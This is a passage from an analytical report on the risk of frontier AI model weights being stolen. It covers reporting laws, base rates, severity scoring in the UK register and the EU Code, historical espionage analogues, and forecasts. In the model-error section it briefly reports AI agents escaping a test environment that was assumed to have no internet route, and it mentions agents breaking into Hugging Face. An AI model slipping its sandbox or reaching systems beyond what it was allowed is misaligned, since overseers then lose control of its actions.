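New York came close to a broader rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed counted a theft of weights as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it moved closer to California's law, including in some key definitions. The clause on weights in the rewriting bill, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), matches California's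 word for word. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Deaths and injuries have separate entries with later deadlines, so a theft apparently doesn't have to injure anyone to be reportable. The code also counts unauthorised access to the weights in their secure storage as exfiltration, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

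A lawyer could still dispute that reading. The AI Act's definitions take precedence over the code, and the Act defines a "serious incident" by its harms. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists serious harm to property among these harms, but that might or might not cover copied files. The firm's *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes the code as voluntary and its criteria for reporting serious incidents as unsettled.

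| Rule | Must a developer report a theft that injures nobody? | Deadline | Do reports become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, unless catastrophic harm follows | 15 days | No; an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as rewritten | No, unless catastrophic harm follows | 72 hours | No; an anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably yes, for companies that signed | 5 days | No; the authorities keep them confidential |

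Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and officials must omit from the yearly summaries anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A summary that lists no weight thefts would therefore be poor evidence that none had occurred. The European reports could give officials a much better idea of how many thefts have occurred without changing what the public knows.

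American securities rules may add more to the public record. A listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, unless the Attorney General grants a delay on grounds of national security or public safety. Microsoft disclosed its email breach this way. But the duty did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for most of the past three years, because they were private companies.

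### Why the next three years may differ

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, and there are good reasons to doubt that theft has one. A frontier model can do far more for a thief now than it could in 2023, so more people probably want to steal one. Attackers also have better tools. Kutscher put most breaches in 2025 down to ordinary human and organisational failures, not directly to AI. But most of the empty record comes from before attackers could use agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

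Criminals have become faster in other ways. The median time between one group breaking into a company and passing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that used to have a working day to act on a first alarm may now have almost no time.

Defences change too. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, which gives them a reason to protect them properly. Nobody knows which side is improving faster, and the answer has a large effect on the limit. For five developers over three years with full disclosure:

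| Assumption about the rate | Upper limit for next year, per developer |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.04 |
| Stays constant | 0.20 |
| Doubles every year | 0.69 |

If the rate doubles, the early years tell us little, because thefts would have been rare then anyway.

### Multiplying the links

With so short a record, an analyst may prefer to estimate the probability of each step from attempted theft to harm and multiply them. The result is exact only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An easy mistake is to use each step's average probability instead, which treats the steps as independent.

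Suppose half of all attempts come from a capable state, for which each of the five links after the attempt holds 90% of the time. The other half come from amateurs, for whom each link holds 10% of the time. Averaged over all attempts, each link holds 50% of the time, and multiplying the five averages gives a 3% chance of completing the chain. The true chance is about 30%, because the state completes the chain in 59% of its attempts and the amateurs almost never do. Multiplying the averages gives an answer more than nine times too low because an attempt that gets past one link is probably the state's. After the first link, the state accounts for nine in ten of the remaining attempts, so the second link holds 82% of the time instead of 50%.

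Dependence can also make the shortcut overstate the risk. Suppose half of the targets are developers with weak protection and modest models, where a thief gets the weights 90% of the time but can do serious harm with them only 10% of the time. The other half have strong protection and powerful models, and the figures are reversed. Both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%, but the true chance of serious harm is 9% at either kind of developer.

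If twenty independent theft attempts each have a 3% chance of success, there is a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all twenty face the same barrier and it has no flaw, they will all fail. An analyst has to decide how much of the uncertainty comes from luck, which varies between attempts, and how much comes from not knowing whether the defence works.

### The chance that the risk model is wrong

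A developer might respond to all this with a detailed security assessment that finds only a tiny chance of theft. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

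P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

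The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In another study they cite, about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though largely from rounding and copying. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's estimate that the odds of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster were below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error somewhere in the physics is far greater than that.

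Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, model and calculations, any of which can be wrong. For weight theft, the background theory might be that future attackers will behave like past ones. The model would include a list of routes to the weights and assumptions about which barriers hold. For example, OpenAI's researchers assumed their test environment had no route to the internet, but the agents in it found one.

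Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft in a year. If there is a 5% chance that its assessment missed an important route, and a 10% chance of theft in that case, the overall chance is about 1 in 200, some fifty times higher. These inputs are invented, but almost any realistic chance of a mistake would raise the overall chance far above the original figure.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller than calculated, but an estimate already close to zero has hardly any room to fall. The correction matters much less for moderate estimates. If the developer had started from a 20% chance of theft, the same doubts would bring it down to 19.5%. Model error is therefore a strong reason to distrust a claim that theft is practically impossible, but it doesn't suggest that theft is likely.

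A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If another team would overlook the same route only one time in five, the chance that the route goes unnoticed falls from 5% to 1%, and the overall chance of theft falls to about 1 in 900. But if both teams work from the same faulty diagram of the network, the second argument adds almost nothing.

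## How is severity rated for a harm nobody has observed?

Analysts rate the severity of an unobserved harm by describing a scenario and estimating how much damage it would do. They may base the rating on the worst outcome they find credible, the typical outcome, or the average of all outcomes weighted by probability. For weight theft, the same assumptions can produce a rating of "catastrophic" under the first method and "moderate" under the second. The British government's risk register uses a version of the first method, while the EU's code for AI developers lets companies choose. Past thefts of dangerous knowledge give some guidance on how bad such a theft can be, but the best-known cases differ from weight theft in important ways.

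### Three meanings of "severe"

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone steals a frontier model's weights, and that 80% of such thefts lead only to commercial loss, 19% to serious harm and 1% to catastrophe. These figures and the costs in the last column are invented.

| Outcome | Chance if a theft happens | Chance per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial loss | 80% | 8% | £300 million |
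| Serious harm | 19% | 1.9% | £3 billion |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 0.1% | £50 billion |

An analyst who rates the worst credible outcome will call this risk catastrophic, provided she thinks that a 1-in-100 outcome is credible. One who rates the typical outcome will call it moderate, because four thefts in five cost only money and not a huge amount of it. A third analyst might calculate the average cost of a theft:

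0.80 × £0.3 billion + 0.19 × £3 billion + 0.01 × £50 billion = £1.31 billion

That is more than four times the cost of the typical theft but a small fraction of the cost of the worst. The three analysts could accept every number in the table and still each rate the risk differently.

The best rule depends on what the rating is for. Someone planning hospital capacity needs the worst case, because a hospital that can cope with it can cope with the rest. A company's security manager may care more about what the next incident will probably look like. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average severity.

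Each rule also has a weakness. Rating by the worst case ignores how rare it is. Rating by the typical outcome would still give "moderate" even if the catastrophe destroyed a country. The average counts every outcome, but it can depend almost entirely on the one analysts understand least. If the catastrophe cost £1 trillion instead of £50 billion, the average would rise to £10.8 billion, and more than 90% of that would come from the 1-in-100 outcome.

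All three are ratings of conditional severity, which is how severe the theft would be if it happened. The analyst then multiplies the average cost by the 10% chance of a theft to get an expected loss of £131 million a year.

### The British register

The British government publishes a list of the most serious dangers to the country, based on a classified assessment. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's guide, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

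Officials agree on the scenario before anyone scores it. Departments then fill in a spreadsheet with the scenario's likelihood and impacts, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The likelihood score is therefore the chance of that particular scenario, not of any event of the same kind.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives figures for some of the scales:

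| Score | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost | Likelihood (scored separately) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 1–5% |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | 5–25% |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 25% |

Departments score impact by assessing seven kinds of harm, including deaths, costs, disruption to essential services, damage to the environment and effects on security and international relations. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe of these drive the overall score.

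The top band has no upper limit, which is a serious drawback for rating weight theft. A disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 20 million would both score 5. Ro Khanna warned AI companies that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, but on this scale that outcome would get the same score as a very bad flood. The people most worried about stolen weights tend to be thinking of outcomes far up that band.

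Officials estimate the chance of an attack over two years and the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster. A danger with a 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years and a 9.6% chance over five, so it would score 3 for likelihood as an attack and 4 as an accident.

On these scales, the invented theft risk could appear in three different places:

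| Scenario | Impact score | Chance within two years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that leads to commercial loss | 3 | 15% | 4 |
| Theft that leads to serious harm | 4 | 3.8% | 3 |
| Theft that leads to catastrophe | 5 | 0.2% | On the border between 1 and 2 |

All three entries are correct, because each pairs a scenario's impact with that scenario's own likelihood. Which one counts as the reasonable worst case depends on whether officials regard a 1-in-500 chance as a highly unlikely extreme. The likelihood scale has a band for even lower chances, so rarity alone wouldn't keep the catastrophe off the register.

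### The evidence behind a British score

Officials can score a danger that has never occurred. For accidents and natural disasters, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh what the attackers want to do against what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are, then turn these judgements into a percentage.

Some evidence of each kind exists for weight theft. The distillation campaigns are evidence of intent, and RAND's scores are evidence of capability. The developers' vulnerability is harder for outsiders to assess because the most useful security tests are confidential. Officials with access to intelligence and to the companies could probably make a better estimate than any outsider.

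Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the scores. Each score gets a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The register shows this uncertainty as lines extending from each risk's dot, and the lines for a catastrophic weight theft would have to be very long.

In 2026, UK officials added a scenario to the National Risk Register in which attackers take over a water company's control systems and cut off water to a large population. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. According to the guide, officials added the scenario after reports of cyberattacks on the water sector. They projected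 a larger attack from real ones, much as analysts of weight theft reason from breaches at AI companies.

The guide does not mention model weights in its account of what changed in 2026. It classes the growing effects of AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government assesses such risks separately because the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them, as it explained in the 2025 register.

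Weight theft would fit awkwardly into either group. The theft and a cyberattack with the stolen model would each be a single event, but a rival state's gain in technology would build up over years. The register also mainly scores harm within the United Kingdom. If someone stole weights from a company in California, officials would count only the damage to British people and businesses.

### What the EU Code asks of developers

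In the EU, companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) rate the dangers of their own models. The code's safety chapter covers "systemic risks", large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

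The company must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, but it can choose the format. It may use a single label such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The code therefore accepts estimates in words alone, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this step as quantifying the probability and severity of harm. The article presents the step as a major advance on what companies did before.

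It also doesn't set a common scale of deaths or costs, or define "severity" as the worst, typical or average outcome. Two developers could therefore look at the same evidence and both comply, even if one rated the danger "critical" and the other "moderate". Anyone comparing their ratings would first have to read the scenarios behind them.

The code is more demanding about the evidence behind an estimate. A company has to gather general information about the risk, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews, and test the model, for example by measuring how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. It then has to work out how particular scenarios could lead to harm. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the results of each step should inform the others. For instance, if the scenarios show that a harm depends on one ability, the company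 should test for that ability.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier above what its current model has reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, including the possibility that tests missed some of what the model can do. The code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration, but nobody can check past ratings of weight theft against outcomes, because no confirmed frontier theft has followed any of them.

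The code treats theft as one of the ways a model's dangers could get out of the company's control, rather than as a fifth systemic risk. This is sensible, since the severity of a theft depends on what the stolen model can do. A company that finds its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to protect the weights with that in mind. The code also includes a version of the marginal-risk argument, by exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. It does not explain how to apply this exemption to a model that is weaker than the best open model at most tasks but better at hacking.

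| | British register | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the rating | Government departments, with outside experts to challenge them | The developer of the model |
| What "severity" means | The impact of a reasonable worst case | The developer decides |
| Scale | The same for every danger | The developer's own |
| Period | Two years for attacks, five for other dangers | No fixed period for the estimate |
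| Main evidence | Data, modelling and expert analysis; for attacks, intent, capability and vulnerability | Incident records, forecasts, expert views, model tests and scenarios |

Both schemes can be used without a confirmed case, but they don't give a figure for how often a theft leads to disaster. Analysts can look for that figure in a reference class, a group of past events similar to the one they are judging.

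### Atomic espionage

The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Others at the laboratory, including Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed on secrets. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

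Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb, and a US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that it saved at least eighteen months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. By these estimates, it would have needed five or six years without espionage, so spying cut the time by between a fifth and a third.

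They couldn't save more time because the Soviet Union was short of uranium as well as knowledge. It had to find the ore, build reactors and make plutonium, and a description of the bomb did little to speed that up. Soviet physicists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

More than seventy years after this theft, historians know who took what and when, but they still disagree about how severe the consequences were. The same committee thought that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in history. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the spies mostly saved the Soviet Union time. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950, within months of the test, and some historians think that having the bomb made him bolder. If they are right, the theft contributed to a war that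 killed more than two million people. Otherwise, the extra eighteen months may have changed rather little.

The comparison with weights works best for theft by a rival state. Fuchs was an insider, the Soviet Union already had its own serious programme, and the benefit is best measured in time saved. The comparison also suggests looking for shortages that stolen information can't fix, such as uranium for the Soviet Union and perhaps chips for a state with stolen weights.

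The comparison fails in other respects. Fuchs handed over instructions for making a weapon, while stolen weights are the finished product. A state that already had the servers might use a stolen model within months, so the harm could come much sooner. But a bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, whereas a stolen model loses much of its advantage as free models catch up. Also, everyone knew after August 1945 what the stolen design could do, while nobody has seen the worst use of a frontier model.

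### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. It tried to sell them, and on 14 April 2017 it published some of the most powerful. One of them, EternalBlue, broke into computers through a flaw in Windows file sharing.

Twenty-eight days later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files and demanded payment. It disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The health department later estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. A more destructive program, NotPetya, followed on 27 June, 74 days after the tools appeared. It entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software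 and used EternalBlue, among other methods, to spread inside their networks. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

On the British register's cost scale, £92 million scores 2. NotPetya's worldwide damage, about £8 billion at the exchange rate of the time, would score 4 if the scale covered worldwide costs. These scores leave out cancelled operations and other harm that is hard to price. Still, publishing some of the best hacking tools for free did not cause a catastrophe on that scale, which is a reason not to assume that publishing a stolen model would.

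This case resembles weight theft because the stolen goods were files. The NSA couldn't recall them, other people repurposed them within weeks, and most of the victims had no connection to the agency. The case also shows how much severity depends on what the thief does next. The Shadow Brokers had the tools for at least eight months before publishing the ones that led to WannaCry, and the worldwide damage came after publication. The harm from a stolen model could likewise be very different if a state kept it secret than if an activist put it online.

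A stolen frontier model would differ from EternalBlue in important ways, though. EternalBlue was small enough to run on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs at least one expensive server. The NSA built its tools to break into computers, whereas most of what a general-purpose model can do is harmless. Microsoft had also released a fix for the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before EternalBlue was published, so anyone who had installed it was protected. No single fix would protect people against a stolen model, because defenders would have to repair each flaw that the model found.

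### What two famous cases can't supply

Atomic espionage and the Shadow Brokers leak are well known partly because they had large consequences. An analyst who used only these two cases to estimate how often a theft of dangerous knowledge ends badly would get a meaningless figure close to 100%.

Less dramatic cases are easy to overlook. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools, which a former employee had stolen. The loss was huge for the agency, but it led to no publicly known attack on the scale of WannaCry. This is probably in large part because WikiLeaks published mostly descriptions of the tools rather than working copies.

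The NovelAI theft and the LLaMA and Miqu leaks are a poor guide to the damage that a stolen frontier model could do now. None of them is known to have led to a major incident, which suggests low severity, but those models could do far less than current ones.

The choice of reference class can therefore determine the rating before any analysis begins. The historical cases are more useful for identifying what makes a theft worse: whether the thief can use the stolen material immediately, whether it becomes public, and whether defenders have a fix ready. They can't justify the worked example's 1% chance of catastrophe or any other specific figure.

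### How severity scores go wrong

A common mistake is to count likelihood twice. In the worked example, the average theft costs £1.31 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is £131 million a year. If an analyst enters £131 million as the impact and 10% a year as the likelihood, anyone who multiplies the two will get £13 million, a tenth of the correct figure. People make the same mistake informally when they lower a severity rating because the event "will probably never happen", and then lower the priority again because the likelihood is small.

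Another mistake is to give every theft the severity of the worst misuse. In the example, there is a 19% chance that someone steals the weights within two years. Pairing that chance with the impact of a catastrophe would score the risk 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. According to the 2026 guide, officials give the same scores to a pandemic caused by an unknown disease. The correct likelihood for the catastrophic scenario is 0.2%, so the mistake overstates it by a factor of about 95.

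A writer can easily pair the severity of one kind of theft with the likelihood of another, for example by saying that a theft could be catastrophic and then that experts expect thefts to succeed. Both statements could be true, but the first may be about a state stealing an unreleased model and the second about any thief stealing any model. A reader will naturally put them together and conclude that a catastrophe is likely.

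A score can also look precise when it rests on a guess, as with the example's 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If the chance of theft could be anywhere from 2% to 30% a year, and the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, then the yearly chance of catastrophe runs from 0.002% to 3%, a range of 1,500 to one. On the British scale, the likelihood score could be anything from 1 to 4.

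Official scores can also change a lot. The 2025 register gave the failure of water infrastructure an impact score of 1, the lowest, and the 2026 guide gives it a 5. The guide attributes the increase to further analysis, which indicated much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected. The new score may well be better, but anyone who planned around the old one would have been badly misled. Water supply is also a much more familiar subject than the misuse of stolen AI.

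Arithmetic on the scores themselves makes this worse. Someone might average the impact scores for the three outcomes in the example:

0.80 × 3 + 0.19 × 4 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.21

This average score rounds to 3, or "moderate", but the average cost is £1.31 billion, which scores 4. Averaging the scores gives the wrong answer because it treats the steps on the cost scale as equal, when each step stands for about ten times as much money as the one before. The second decimal place makes the wrong score look more reliable than a plain "moderate" would.

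### Should anyone score such a risk at all?

A sceptic could reasonably say that careful scoring is wasted effort here. A severity score for a flood summarises many past floods, but catastrophic weight theft has no confirmed case, so its score summarises only what some people imagine. When both appear on the same grid, readers will treat them as the same kind of information. Scoring may also do harm, because whoever writes the scenario can get almost any rating they want, and the number makes their opinion look like a finding. On this view, it would be more honest to describe the danger in words and admit that nobody can rate it.

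Much of this is true. The British government accepts part of it by keeping chronic risks off its grid. It has also learned how much can depend on a single scenario. Editions of the register before 2023 based their pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza, and officials began to use more varied scenarios after Covid-19.

But developers and governments still have to judge a risk they refuse to score. A developer has to decide how much to spend on protecting its weights, and a government has to decide whether weight theft deserves more attention than attacks on the water supply. Bengio and colleagues explain that governments commissioned their report so that institutions could respond to AI risks in proportion to how severe and likely they are. That requires some idea of both. Officials who don't write down their judgement will still act on it, and outsiders will find it harder to challenge.

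Rough numbers can also show which decisions depend on the guess. If a security measure costs £20 million a year and halves the chance of theft in the worked example, it saves about £65 million a year on average. It still saves about £40 million with the catastrophe left out, so the developer can decide to buy it without settling the argument about catastrophes. A measure with the same effect that costs £500 million a year is worth buying only if a catastrophe would cost more than about £920 billion, and anyone who recommends it on these grounds has to defend that figure.

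The sceptic is right to object to a single overall score for weight theft, because it would hide nearly everything that matters. The objection is much weaker against an assessment that rates several scenarios, gives each its own likelihood and a range instead of a single number, and notes which figures someone made up.

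## When is the harm expected, and how far do experts agree?

In a small poll in November 2024, most of the AI security specialists who answered expected a state to steal frontier model weights from an American company before 2030. Hardly anyone has predicted a date for the large-scale harm that might follow, which depends on what the stolen model can do. Experts agree most that weights are a target and that developers couldn't keep out the most capable states. They agree much less about when a theft will happen and whether it would be catastrophic. Many of their statements draw on RAND's 2024 report, so there are fewer independent opinions than sources.

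### Four dates behind one "time horizon"

Someone who calls weight theft a "two-year risk" could be thinking of any of these dates:

- when a theft becomes feasible, because some attacker could get past the defences
- when the first theft occurs
- when the public learns of it
- when someone uses the stolen model to do large-scale harm

The gaps between these dates can be long, and their order can vary. A theft may be feasible for years before anyone tries, so harm isn't necessarily near even if a state could steal a model today. The public may never hear of a theft, or may hear only because investigators traced an attack back to a stolen model, in which case the harm would come before the disclosure. The lack of a publicly known case therefore doesn't mean that theft is still too difficult.

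The date of the harm also depends on which model the thief takes. A copy can do roughly what the original could do on the day of the theft, so the earliest date for a given kind of misuse is

H = max(C, F) + t

where C is the date when a developer first has a model capable of that harm, F is the date when the thief can first get past the defences around it, and t is the time the thief needs to prepare. Suppose that F is 2026, t is six months and only a model built in 2030 could do the harm in question. The harm can't come before the middle of 2030, and a theft in 2027 wouldn't bring it closer unless the thief used the stolen model to build a better one. For a large cyberattack, C may already have passed, so the harm could follow a theft within months.

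*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the real risk to American interests is the theft of models that developers use internally and haven't released. If that is right, the first theft might matter little compared with a later one.

Expectations about when a stolen model could cause a catastrophe vary widely. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people, most of whom work or have worked for the American government. 63% expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence (able to match people at most intellectual work) by 2032, and 80% by 2035. Someone who thinks only such a system could cause a catastrophe might therefore place it in the 2030s while believing that theft is feasible now.

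### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might develop. In the scenario, China is falling behind in early 2027 and steals the weights of the leading American model, Agent-2.

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) took RAND's five classes of attacker and gave each security level a stricter definition. A company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. Dean then estimated, mostly from the companies' incentives, when a fictional leading developer would reach each level: level 2 in December 2024, level 3 by December 2026, level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December 2027. Many state-sponsored groups belong to the fourth class, so by these estimates the company couldn't reliably stop them until well into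 2027.

In the scenario, theft is feasible from the start and happens in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month, though that doesn't mean the public does. The theft mainly intensifies the race between the two countries, and there is no single attack that uses the stolen model.

Dean also polled ten participants in a security workshop in January 2025. They gave a 46.9% chance that the government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month, which he adjusted upwards because he expected closer government scrutiny. They gave a 41.5% chance that a very large American data centre would meet level 5 before 2028, and he again assumed that it would. If the two events were independent, their figures would give only a 19% chance of both. Dean discloses these adjustments, and a scenario has to choose one course of events, but its date for the theft is a plausible choice rather than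 a measured probability.

Dean also predicted that the best AI model would solve all 40 hacking exercises in a test called Cybench by December 2026, and this seems to have happened early. Meserole (2026) told Congress in June, in *The AI Security Landscape*, that Anthropic's Mythos had already completed every exercise, though perhaps not under Dean's conditions on cost and number of attempts. This supports Dean's view of how fast hacking ability would grow, but it isn't evidence about whether developers' defences are as weak as he expected.

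### What polls and markets have asked

Dean also reports the November 2024 poll, which took place at a workshop in Berkeley. Of the 27 participants who answered, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of the 27 who agreed, not the chance of theft. Someone who thought the chance was 55% would have agreed, and so would someone who thought it was 95%. With a random sample of 27 specialists, the true level of agreement among specialists could still be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. This sample wasn't random, and people who attend workshops on AI security probably worry about it more than their colleagues do.

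The lack of a publicly confirmed theft since then is only weak evidence against their estimate. Suppose they meant a chance of exactly 50%, with the risk constant from November 2024 to the end of 2029. The chance of a theft by early December 2026 would then be 24%. If 30% of thefts became public, the chance that the public would know of one by then would be only 8%.

Questions on forecasting sites cover slightly different events. In Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…*, people bet play money on whether Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose a theft before 2027. The company must say that it "suffered a cyberattack (which took place after market creation)" and that it "believes that the weights of at least one of its proprietary models were stolen". A theft doesn't count if the company keeps it secret or if only a government reveals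 it. The stolen model doesn't have to be a frontier model.

The price on 9 May 2026 was 41%, which looks too high. With less than eight months left, it implied about 0.8 disclosures a year. If 30% of thefts became public, that would mean 2.7 thefts a year at four companies, twenty times the rate implied by the workshop poll. Disclosure of an older, still secret theft would also have counted, but this can't plausibly explain the whole difference. The market was so small that one bet of 78 units of play money moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The automated account that placed it estimated the chance at 18%, and another put it at about 25%, because someone has to break in and take the weights, and the company then has to admit it.

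Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a broader question about whether the weights of "any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab" will be "stolen or leaked before January 1, 2030". A leak by an approved researcher or the theft of a small or outdated model would count. Only six people had answered by late December 2024, too few for a useful forecast.

In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters estimated the chance that a leak or hack would release OPT-175B, a Meta model, by the start of 2023. Their median estimate was 1%, and it didn't happen. About two months after the deadline, Meta's next large language model, LLaMA, leaked. The forecasters were right about OPT-175B, but because the question covered only that model, their 1% would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge Meta's security.

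| Forecast | What has to happen | Deadline | Value | Date of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | China steals the leading American model | Early 2027 | A scenario, with no stated probability | April 2025 |
| Workshop poll reported by Dean | A state steals frontier weights from an American company | Before 2030 | 21 of 27 call it "most likely" | November 2024 |
| Manifold, four developers | One of them discloses a theft | Before 2027 | 41% | 9 May 2026 |
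| Manifold, Russian actor | A theft occurs and someone publicly attributes it to Russians | Before 2030 | 50%, from very few traders | December 2025 |
| Metaculus, any frontier developer | A theft or a leak | Before 2030 | Only six forecasters | 28 December 2024 |

The Russian forecast is from *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier AI developer*, which counts the theft of a partly trained model if training was at least 70% complete. A general accusation against "state-sponsored actors" would not count. None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for large-scale harm.

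No large expert survey appears to have asked for the probability or date of a weight theft. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents more than 70 questions, and 72% ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats. The item closest to weight theft, cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, was ranked in the top three by 39%. An adversary can misuse an open or hosted model without stealing its weights, so neither figure measures concern about weight theft.

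### How other fields measure agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, grades evidence and agreement separately. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on the evidence's type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. It uses both ratings to set its confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. It has a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and generally uses those terms only when its confidence is high.

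The World Economic Forum asks people in business, government, universities and other organisations to score the severity of each global risk from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten. In the 2026 edition, harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, so respondents evidently expect most of the harm later. The survey does not list weight theft separately, and a respondent who expected a theft next year could still give AI a low two-year score because they expected the damage to come later.

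The Forum's average scores can hide disagreement. A risk averages 4 out of 7 if every respondent gives it a 4, but also if half give it a 1 and half give it a 7. The scores also don't show whether respondents had good evidence or only a strong impression.

This matters because agreement based on little evidence can collapse suddenly. Suppose two panels each agree on an 80% chance that a certain kind of break-in succeeds. A survey would find them equally united, even if one panel knows of five past attempts, four of them successful, and the other knows of 500, with 400 successes. If one more attempt then fails, the observed success rate drops to 67% for the first panel but stays at almost exactly 80% for the second.

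Agreement can also rest on a single bad source. In 2002 American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. They relied largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. By contrast, scientists who agree that the planet is warming can point to thermometers on land, floats in the ocean, satellites and melting ice, so an error in one of these would not invalidate the others.

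### Four claims inside "the experts agree"

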